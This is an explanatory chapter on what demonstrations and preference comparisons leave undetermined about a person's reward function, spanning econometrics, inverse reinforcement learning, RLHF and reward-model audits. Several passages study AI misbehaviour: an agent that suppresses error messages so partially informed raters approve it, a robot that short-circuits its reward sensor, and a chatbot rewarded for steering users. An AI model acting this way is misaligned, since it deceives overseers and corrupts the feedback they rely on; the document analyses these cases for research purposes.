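Economists model repeated choices by giving each option a utility that depends on the circumstances, plus a random shock that the person sees but the economist doesn't. Kang proves that if the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, the standard assumption, this is the same model as the entropy-maximising one. Economists and researchers who use the entropy-maximising model explain the noise differently, but no one could determine from a record of choices which explanation is right.

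John Rust stated in 1994 that models of dynamic discrete decisions are in general not identifiable. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed exactly how much an economist must assume to identify the utilities. If the economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present utility and future value of one reference option in every state, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. If the economist fixes these differently, another set fits equally well.

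The discount factor matters because, as Charles Manski showed in 1993, any model of people who look ahead has an equivalent in which nobody does. Someone who stays at school may want the higher wage it leads to, or may just like school. Given the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, Magnac and Thesmar can recover some comparisons between plans even when the future value of the reference option is unknown. They can calculate how much better it is to take some option now and the reference option next time than to take the reference option both times, if the person acts optimally afterwards.

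*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes how AI researchers worked out in steps what demonstrations leave undetermined. Ng and Russell analysed optimal policies with rewards that depend on the state. Cao and colleagues analysed entropy-maximising policies with rewards that depend on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues then added Boltzmann-rational policies and let the reward also depend on the next state, which introduces successor redistribution.

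Kang's 2026 lecture note combines the economic and AI results in one theorem. Two reward functions of state and action produce the same entropy-maximising policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang writes the potential with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because the potential can be any function. The note also presents an estimator that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues developed in 2025 to learn rewards from a fixed log of decisions.

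Van der Laan and colleagues use the class to answer questions without choosing a member of it. Switching from one member to another changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between two policies stays the same. In the two-state world, always going to state 2 is worth 10 more than always going to state 1 under the original reward function, the shaped one, and the one made of logarithms of choice probabilities. An analyst can therefore use those logarithms as the rewards when comparing policies.

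Van der Laan and colleagues use this to construct confidence intervals for quantities such as how much someone would lose if a platform removed one of their options or a hospital restricted its treatments. They warn that the method generally requires the transition probabilities and discount factor to be the same as when the data were collected.

### Watching people in more than one environment

Watching Vera both before and after the bus becomes unreliable can do more than separate A from B. Suppose her share of bus mornings falls from 73% to 12% once the bus is punctual only half the time. With β = 1, the bus was ahead of the bicycle by 1 and is now behind by 2. Write $p$, $l$ and $b$ for the rewards of a punctual bus trip, a late bus trip and a bicycle trip:

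$$0.8p + 0.2l - b = 1, \qquad 0.5p + 0.5l - b = -2.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.3(p - l) = 3$, so being late lowers Vera's reward by 10. Substituting this back gives $p - b = 3$. The observer now knows all three rewards up to a common constant, and they match A.

Amin and Singh studied what an observer could learn about an agent's rewards by choosing the environments it acts in. Some ambiguity would always remain, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, never affects optimal behaviour in their setting. They treat this as a choice of units. The rest of the ambiguity comes from having seen too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a location x. It may want only x, or it may also get some reward from a location y on the way. In a maze where x is at least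 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it gets some reward there too.

If the observer can set up any transition probabilities, a simple procedure finds the whole reward function. First, the observer finds the best state through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between paired states by staying in one or moving to the other. A second tournament finds the worst state. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each experiment in this stage tests all the remaining states at once and halves the uncertainty about each, so ten experiments narrow every reward to about a thousandth of the full range. With $d$ states and a permitted error of ε, the whole procedure takes on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ experiments.

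Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic, so they also studied an observer who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One location had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward at some location by more than 5. They report that choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many reward functions as possible, worked well for recovering the rewards.

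In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known reward for each task to the person's unknown one. For example, a driver's known reward might be for parking and the unknown one for courtesy. The known reward fixes the scale of the unknown one, so only an additive constant remains undetermined. If the learner can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

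A learner that cannot choose its tasks has no guarantee of identifying the reward function, because the same task might keep coming up. But a learner that only sees repeats doesn't need the exact reward function, since it can copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$ serious mistakes, whatever tasks it faces, so it can stop surprising the person without identifying what they want.

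Cao and colleagues proved that observing entropy-maximising behaviour in two environments is usually enough to identify the reward function up to a constant, and that the environments may differ only in the discount factor. Suppose a patient person with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient person with a discount factor of 0.5 share the same reward function in the two-state world. The original reward function predicts that both go to state 2 on 73% of steps. The shaped one predicts 73% for the patient person but more than 99% for the impatient person, because it increases the advantage of the better step from 1 to 5 for that person. Observing the impatient person therefore distinguishes two reward functions that predict the same behaviour for the patient person.

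*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward function into the same new function, both people's behaviour fits the new function as well. The method works if this can happen only when the new function differs from the true one by a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a test that a computer can run. For two environments with transition matrices $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$, stack the blocks

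$$\left(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \;\;\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a\right)$$

for all the actions $a$. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank $2n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of states. The two-state example passes, with a rank of 3. The test is less reliable when researchers have to estimate the transition probabilities, because small errors can change the rank.

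These results rest on strong assumptions. The two people must want exactly the same things, and in the results of Cao and of Rolland and colleagues, the reward must depend only on the state and action. The second assumption excludes Vera's reward function A in its present form, because A makes the average bus trip worth 8 in one environment and 5 in the other. Differences in patience wouldn't separate A from B either, because A and B agree on the expected reward of each trip as long as the bus's reliability doesn't change.

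Observing behaviour under a deadline can substitute for observing it under a second discount factor. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour over a fixed number of steps can determine the reward function up to a constant, if the observer knows the value of the final state and the actions lead to varied enough paths. If the final state has no value in itself, only the immediate reward matters on the last step. An agent with the original reward function would then still go to state 2 on 73% of last steps, while an agent with the shaped one would do so on nearly 100%.

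Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the demonstrations cover. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward function is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including what people do. Weather is one example. Vera may love sunny mornings, but she can't make them more common, so an extra reward for sunshine would not change her choices in any environment.

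Restricting the form of the reward function can also shrink the class. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is easier to identify if it is a weighted sum of a few known features. Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, is meant to learn the reward and the potential separately. Kang shows that even with ideal training it recovers only the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which the observer could already work out from the demonstrations. Recovering the reward from these requires that it depend only on the state, that every action have a deterministic outcome, and that the states be suitably connected. These restrictions help only if they are true, and demonstrations from a single environment may not be enough to detect a false one.

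### Conventions that pick one member

Economists often use a *normalisation* that sets the reward for one action in each state to zero, then calculate the other rewards from there. Magnac and Thesmar's theorem guarantees that exactly one reward function will then fit, once the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks are fixed. But a suitable convention can select any member of the class.

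In the two-state world, each convention leads to a different reward function. If going to state 1 earns zero, the only reward function that fits is the original one, which gives 1 for every step to state 2. If staying put earns zero, the only one that fits is the shaped one, which gives 10 for arriving in state 2 and −10 for leaving. The −10 results from the convention, so it is not evidence that the person hates leaving state 2. If the rewards for the two actions in each state must add up to zero, every step to state 2 earns 0.5 and every step to state 1 earns −0.5.

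Kang therefore stresses that fixing the reward of one action is a normalisation, not a restriction on what people can want. The rules of thumb IRL researchers use to choose among reward functions have a similar role. Amin and Singh describe Ng and Russell's rule, which favours reward functions that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, with few nonzero rewards. The rule gives a definite answer, but no demonstration supports that answer over the other reward functions in the class.

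The same equation can express real knowledge if there is evidence for it. Van der Laan and colleagues allow the analyst to fix the average reward in each state, and they suggest taking the figures from a separate dataset in which rewards were recorded. For example, if Vera's employer docks her pay when she is late, the payroll records would be evidence about what a late trip costs her.

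## What preference comparisons leave undetermined

Another way to find out how much Vera minds a late trip is to ask her, and even one answer can shift the odds between A and B. What we can learn from further questions depends on what she compares and how she makes mistakes.

Skalse and colleagues worked out the equivalence classes, or bounds on them, for several kinds of comparison. A *trajectory* here is a complete sequence of steps from a starting state onwards, and a *fragment* is any finite stretch of steps, including a single step or none. The table assumes unlimited answers. Where the person makes mistakes, it also assumes that they are Boltzmann-rational and that the observer knows their β.

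| What the person compares | What the answers leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Fragments, with Boltzmann noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Fragments, without mistakes | At least the scale of the rewards and the rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
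| Trajectories, without mistakes | At least the shaping in the second row, the scale and the rewards for unreachable steps; the exact class is unknown |
| Lotteries over trajectories | The shaping in the second row, the scale and the rewards for unreachable steps |

Noisy comparisons of fragments leave so little open because an observer can ask the person to compare a single step with nothing happening at all. The empty fragment has a return of zero. If $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the step, the Boltzmann formula gives

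$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the two-state world with β = 1, a person with the original reward function prefers staying in state 2 to nothing 73% of the time, and a person with the shaped one does so 50% of the time. Demonstrations could not distinguish these two reward functions.

The theorem relies on unlimited data, and some of the questions it uses would have to be repeated a great many times. Vera would choose nothing over a punctual bus trip, worth 10, about once in 22,000 times, and nothing over a bicycle trip, worth 7, about once in 1,100 times. Asking her to choose between the two trips takes far fewer repetitions, because she picks the bicycle about one time in twenty.

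Comparing complete trajectories reveals the differences between their returns, so an observer learns every return up to one common constant. If every trajectory starts in state 1, the original and shaped reward functions give each trajectory the same return, so no comparison can distinguish them. If trajectories can also start in state 2, comparisons can distinguish the two functions, because moving from state 1 to state 2 and staying there has a return of 10 under both, but starting in state 2 and staying there has a return of 10 under the original and 0 under the shaped one.

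### Why mistakes are informative

Suppose Vera never makes a mistake and ranks a punctual bus trip above a bicycle trip and a bicycle trip above a late bus trip. Rewards of 10, 7 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 8, 7 and 0. If the bus is punctual 80% of the time, its average reward is 8 under the first set, which is better than the bicycle's 7, and 6.4 under the second, which is worse. An assistant therefore could not work out which to book from her rankings of single trips alone.

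Ranking longer fragments sometimes narrows down the reward function further. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Doing the first action twice earns as much as doing the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another of their examples, the only reward is a positive one for entering a state where nothing more happens, and any positive value produces the same ranking.

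So, as with demonstrations, a person who makes Boltzmann mistakes reveals more than one who makes none.

Choices between lotteries can reveal how far apart two options are in reward, even if the person choosing never makes mistakes. Suppose Vera can either cycle, with a certain outcome, or take a bus that is punctual with probability $q$. If her reward is 10 for a punctual bus, 7 for cycling and 0 for a late bus, she is indifferent when $q$ is 70%. If a punctual bus is worth only 8, she is indifferent at 87.5%. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices like these determine a person's utilities up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, and Skalse and colleagues translated this into a result about rewards.

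Inferring strength of preference from mistakes requires the right model of the mistakes. Suppose someone chooses the better of two options 73% of the time, and the better of another two 99.9% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, the second gap in value is about seven times the first. If the mistakes come from Gaussian noise in how the person values each option, it is about five times the first. The model can be partly checked against the answers, because the gap between options A and C should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. But if someone errs equally often on every question, perhaps through inattention, we can infer only how they rank the options.

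The observer also has to know what the person is judging. The formulas above assume that people compare returns, but they may compare *regret*, meaning how far each fragment falls short of the best behaviour available. In the two-state world, suppose one person has the original reward function and compares returns, while another has the shaped reward function and compares regret. They will answer every question about single steps the same way. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) reports, citing work by Knox and colleagues, that the regret model has better identifiability properties.

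When both clips in a comparison always have the same number of steps, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both returns equally, so someone who compares returns gives the same answers as before. But the change can alter what the agent should do. Suppose a robot's task ends when it reaches a door. With a reward of −1 per step, it should get there as fast as possible, but if the reward is raised to +1, it should never arrive. Comparisons of regret would distinguish these two rewards, because heading for the door is a mistake only under the second.

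### Combining comparisons with other data

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two data sources narrows down the reward function strictly more than using either alone, provided each source settles something the other leaves open. For example, exact values of $Q^*$ rule out potential shaping but do not determine how the reward for a bus trip is divided between punctual and late arrivals. The returns of complete trajectories determine that division but leave some potential shaping possible.

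However, Skalse and colleagues add that most data sources seem to have similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same. For example, any change to the reward function that doesn't affect noisy comparisons of trajectories doesn't affect a Boltzmann-rational person's demonstrations either. Demonstrations could speed up learning while comparisons are scarce, but an observer with unlimited comparisons would learn nothing more about Vera's reward function from watching her commute for ten years. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

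Absolute judgements can provide information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which people's opinions of an answer follow a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and standard deviation that can differ between answers. Comparisons cannot determine both the means and the standard deviations. For example, doubling all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged.

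The paper proves that two absolute questions about each answer are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of its ratings. Suppose the ratings are normally distributed, with 84% above a threshold set at 0 and 50% above a threshold set at 1. Then the mean and standard deviation must both be 1. A simulation confirmed that this method recovers both quantities, while methods that use only comparisons do not. The scale's zero and unit are still conventions, since someone had to assign 0 and 1 to the thresholds.

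### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A standard way to train language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network that scores each answer, to these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well without drifting too far from a reference model.

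Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Both answers in a comparison get the same extra amount, so the predicted choice doesn't change. The best language model doesn't change either. For a given reward function, it is

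$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, τ sets the cost of drifting away from it, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Any $f(x)$ is absorbed by $Z(x)$.

The method that gives the paper its title exploits this freedom. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

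The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Developers can therefore drop it and train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class has a member without the last term. Dropping the term picks one member of the class, as economists' conventions do.

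A reward model's scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a limerick scores 9 and an explanation of vaccines scores 4, it doesn't follow that people value the limerick more. This is harmless as long as the scores are only used to choose between answers to the same prompt. But a chatbot's replies influence what the user asks next. If developers trained it to maximise the sum of its scores over a conversation, an arbitrary bonus for limericks would reward it for steering users towards asking for them.

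*From r to Q* (2024) extends the analysis to single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces. The state is the text so far, and each token is an action. The prompt-dependent amount then becomes potential shaping, provided both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds the same kind of gap in a more abstract setting, where a Bayesian update results from maximising a reward. The update determines how much more reward one option gets than another in a given context, but not the baseline for each context.

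### Raters who see only part of what happened

When raters see everything that happened and choose with Boltzmann noise, their comparisons of trajectories determine the optimal policy, even though they do not fully determine the reward function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows that comparisons can fail to determine the optimal policy when raters see only part of what happened.

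In their model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares the expected returns under that belief. Write $G$ for the list of true returns, $\mathbf{B}$ for the matrix of the rater's beliefs and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ for the matrix that turns a reward function into returns. Even an observer who knows $\mathbf{B}$ exactly can determine $G$ only up to a constant and any member of

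$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}.$$

This set contains every change to the returns that meets two conditions. Some change to the reward function could produce it, and it averages to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater observes.

One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed them. Suppose a rater who sees that log thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation was normal and a 10% chance that errors were suppressed. If a normal installation is worth 10 to the rater and one with suppressed errors is worth 0, the log is worth 9 on average. It is also worth 9 if a normal installation is worth 0 and one with suppressed errors is worth 90. The rater would make the same choices in both cases, but in the second case the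 best agent would always suppress its errors.

Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is optimal. Lang and colleagues tested two versions of RLHF on simulated raters in four small cases. Standard RLHF, which assumes that the rater sees everything, never found the optimal policy. A version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three cases but not in the fourth, where ambiguity remained. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. These experiments are proofs of concept, and the learner was given the simulated rater's exact beliefs. When there is no ambiguity, however, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

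Nobody could write down a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore assume that people think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, raters watching a video sometimes thought that a hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An observer who knew about this mistake could treat the raters' approval as evidence that they value grasping.

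Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to span all the combinations of features that can occur. In the installation example, suppose the only features are normal success and success with suppressed errors. If every log leads the rater to consider the first nine times as likely as the second, an observer learns only the weighted average of their values. A single log that shows the suppression command would change that ratio, and comparing it with the others would determine both values. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent what raters believe, but their results are theoretical.

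### Reward models that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Real datasets compare only a small fraction of possible answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the kinds of answers they cover. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons can identify only the combinations of weights that affect the differences between answers. Suppose one answer in every pair is both more polite and longer than the other, and by the same amount. The comparisons then determine the sum of the weights on politeness and length, but not each weight separately. One reward model could favour polite answers and another long ones, and both would predict the same preference for every pair in the dataset.

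In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on the same comparisons with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to the same short answer about who created Superman. Such variation can be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation partly to limited data and the randomness of training. More comparisons would reduce that part, so the variation doesn't measure the uncertainty that would remain however much data was collected.

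In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a more systematic difference. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the researchers examined ten leading reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, in one word, and used each model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built from Llama to versions of "Freedom".

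Across the ten models, those built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built from Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five about relationships and none about achievement in the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 in the Llama group. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the original language models before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, the difference persisted.

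The language model a developer starts from therefore acts like a prior. Where the comparisons do not favour one reward function over another, the starting model determines which is learned, just as the prior determined the choice between A and B. But nobody chose this model to represent a view about what people want, as a Bayesian would choose a prior. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect in longer answers, where reward models slightly favoured text written by the language model they were built from, even when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

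A reward model also cannot separate answers that its features represent identically. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong and Poupart, 2026) analyses reward models that turn an answer into a list of features and compute a score from those features. Richer features let the model distinguish more answers, but they also expose more disagreements between raters that no single score can fit consistently. If the features are too coarse, the model cannot represent a reward function that depends on the missing distinctions.

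### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) present a method intended to infer the reward that training has instilled in a language model. They say it systematically reduces non-identifiability. To test it on models whose true reward they knew, they trained language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. For each prompt, they then collected one continuation from the trained model and one from the original, and treated the trained model's as the preferred one.

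The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features of the continuation,

$$R_\theta(o) = \theta^\top \phi(o),$$

where the features $\phi(o)$ come from the language model and stay fixed. The weights θ start with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies the likelihood. Computing the exact posterior is impractical, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian in which every weight is independent of the others. They split the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

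The log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix measures the remaining ambiguity. With independent weights, this is the sum of the logarithms of their variances, so a lower number means a narrower posterior. For Llama-3.2-1B, the comparison is between a run with a single round and one with all five.

| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
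| Ability to separate toxic from non-toxic texts (AUROC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Uncertainty about single texts due to the weights | 0.127 | 0.068 |

The researchers also used the inferred rewards to train the original model. With the posterior from the first of the five rounds, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the posteriors from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The method gave similar results for a helpfulness reward, with an accuracy on pairs of about 0.73.

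The training results are good evidence that the later estimates of the reward were more useful. The log-determinant is much weaker evidence that the equivalence class had become any smaller. In exact Bayesian updating, the number of rounds makes no difference, because

$$p(\theta \mid D_1, \ldots, D_5) \propto p(\theta)\, p(D_1 \mid \theta) \cdots p(D_5 \mid \theta),$$

and the same product results if all the data arrive at once. The gap between −196 and −897 must therefore come from a difference in the data or from the approximation. Bou and colleagues do not report how many pairs the single-round run used. If it used a fifth of them, the five-round run simply had more data. If it used them all, the gap may reflect incomplete optimisation, since each round had 3,000 optimisation steps and the five-round run therefore had 15,000.

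The gap is also smaller than it looks, because the determinant compounds a modest change in each weight across all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 features. If the reward has one weight per feature, the typical variance of a weight is about 0.91 after the single-round run and 0.65 after the five-round run, so the typical standard deviation is only 16% lower in the second.

Bou and colleagues treat steady contraction as evidence of growing identifiability and suggest that an expanding posterior would reveal conflicting data or a wrong model. But their model makes expansion impossible if the optimisation in each round converges. The best approximation for round $k$ satisfies

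$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{k,i}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{k-1,i}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\,(\Delta\phi_i)^2,$$

where $\sigma_{k,i}^2$ is the variance of weight $i$, α is a fixed constant like β, $p$ is the predicted probability of the observed preference, and $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in feature $i$ between the two texts. The last term is never negative, so the variances can only fall or stay the same. They would fall even if someone had chosen the preferred text in each pair by tossing a coin. In fact, they would probably fall slightly faster, because $p(1-p)$ is largest when the predictions are close to 50%.

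Assuming that the weights are independent can hide even ambiguity that lies within the model. In the dataset where politeness and length always differ by the same amount, the comparisons depend only on the sum of the two weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the variance of their difference therefore stays at 2, however many comparisons are added. But the approximation treats each comparison as evidence about each weight separately. When it has reduced the variance of each weight to 0.01, it gives their difference a variance of 0.02, a hundredth of the true figure.

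Contraction also cannot rule out a reward function that the model never included. The true reward in the toxicity experiment was the output of a separate neural network, which is unlikely to be an exact weighted sum of Llama's features. And because the inferred reward depends only on the continuation, it cannot represent a reward for staying on the prompt's topic. The posterior can narrow around the best available candidate while the right one is missing, as with the observer who never listed B. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward is restrictive and that weak features can make identification harder.

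The posterior's uncertainty may still be useful as a warning. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the affected texts from the others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.56 for a toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, which is less surprising because the variance of a weighted sum necessarily grows with the size of the features.

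To find out whether a model's training rewarded politeness or length, an auditor would need comparison pairs in which the two vary independently. More rounds of data from the same source would not supply such pairs, and Bou and colleagues made all five of their rounds by splitting a single dataset. As future work, they suggest collecting data where the posterior is most uncertain. But if an approximation gives a variance of 0.02 instead of 2, that method could pass over the pairs the auditor needs.

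## When the person's rationality is unknown

The equivalence classes for demonstrations and comparisons depend on a model of how people choose. Vera usually takes the bus, and an observer who knows she is Boltzmann-rational can tell from this that the bus is better for her. Without knowing how she decides, the observer cannot even tell which option is better, because she might prefer cycling but overestimate how long it takes.

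Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of everything the person would do after any sequence of observations. It is "easy" only in that it removes the usual limits on data and computation, and Christiano still considers it wide open.

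With such a table, a machine could imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, it would also have to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. A more accurate model of behaviour doesn't identify the mistakes, because even a perfectly accurate one reproduces them. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair" in inferring goals. Simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, where people come close to acting rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

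### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this problem by describing a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and the *planner* $p$ is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely, so more observation would add nothing. A pair is *compatible* with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

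They prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy π and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Watching Vera in more environments could separate the reward functions A and B, but it cannot remove this ambiguity. Her policy already includes what she would do in every situation, and a planner that ignores rewards can match her in all of them. A Bayesian runs into the same obstacle when computing the likelihood

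$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

which has no value until someone supplies a prior over planners. After that, the odds between compatible pairs stay where the prior put them, like the odds between A and B. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further assumption.

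Suppose Vera always cycles on dry mornings and always takes the bus on wet ones. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs that fit any policy. The table shows the rewards each pair assigns to Vera's options.

| Planner | Bicycle, dry | Bus, dry | Bicycle, wet | Bus, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows Vera's policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
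| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All three planners choose the bicycle on dry mornings and the bus on wet ones. The planner-reward pairs are $(p_\pi, 0)$, $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, where $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action the policy takes and 0 to every other action.

A further construction starts from the correct pair $(p, R)$. Define the negative of a planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

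$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Vera's behaviour therefore also fits someone who has exactly the opposite goals and is as bad at pursuing them as Vera is good at pursuing hers.

These pairs make identical predictions, but an assistant would act very differently depending on which one it believed. If the reward is zero everywhere, nothing the assistant does matters to Vera. If it is $R_\pi$, everything she does is ideal, including her apparent mistakes. If it is $-R_\pi$, everything she does is an error, and the assistant should try to prevent it, for example by hiding her bicycle on dry mornings. If it is $-R$, the assistant should make her life as bad as it can.

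The same ambiguity makes it hard to recognise manipulation. Suppose Vera buys an expensive bicycle after seeing a manipulative advert. In one compatible pair, she is rational and wants the bicycle; in another, the advert has overridden her planner without changing what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system that shows such adverts may conclude that people like the products they then buy.

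### How costly a wrong guess can be

The bound on possible damage that Armstrong and Mindermann use comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. For example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward reading. If every kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell which reward is false, the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as the same kind of corrupted signal.

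The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let $G$ be the return of the agent's policy under $R$, and let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest returns that any policy could get. The agent's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, is $M - G$. Under $-R$ every return changes sign, so the best policy gets $-m$, the agent gets $-G$, and its regret is $G - m$. Adding the two gives

$$(M - G) + (G - m) = M - m.$$

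At least one of the regrets must therefore be half of $M - m$ or more, and $M - m$ is the regret of the worst policy under $R$. Applying this to the reward function with the most at stake gives

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

If returns range from 0 to 10, an agent that gets 5 under either reward function gets 5 less than the maximum, and an agent that gets more than 5 under one of them falls further below the maximum under the other.

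This worst-case result implies that, without any assumption about the planner, an agent that has studied a person for years has no better guarantee than one that hedges without looking at any data. Reward learning could still usually go well. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because a signal that could be corrupted in any way has no real connection to the true reward.

A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NIPS 2018) objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved this part, since the planner has the same role as their corruption function. The reviewer advised shifting the emphasis to the claim about simplicity, as the paper's main new contribution.

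### Why simplicity does not settle it

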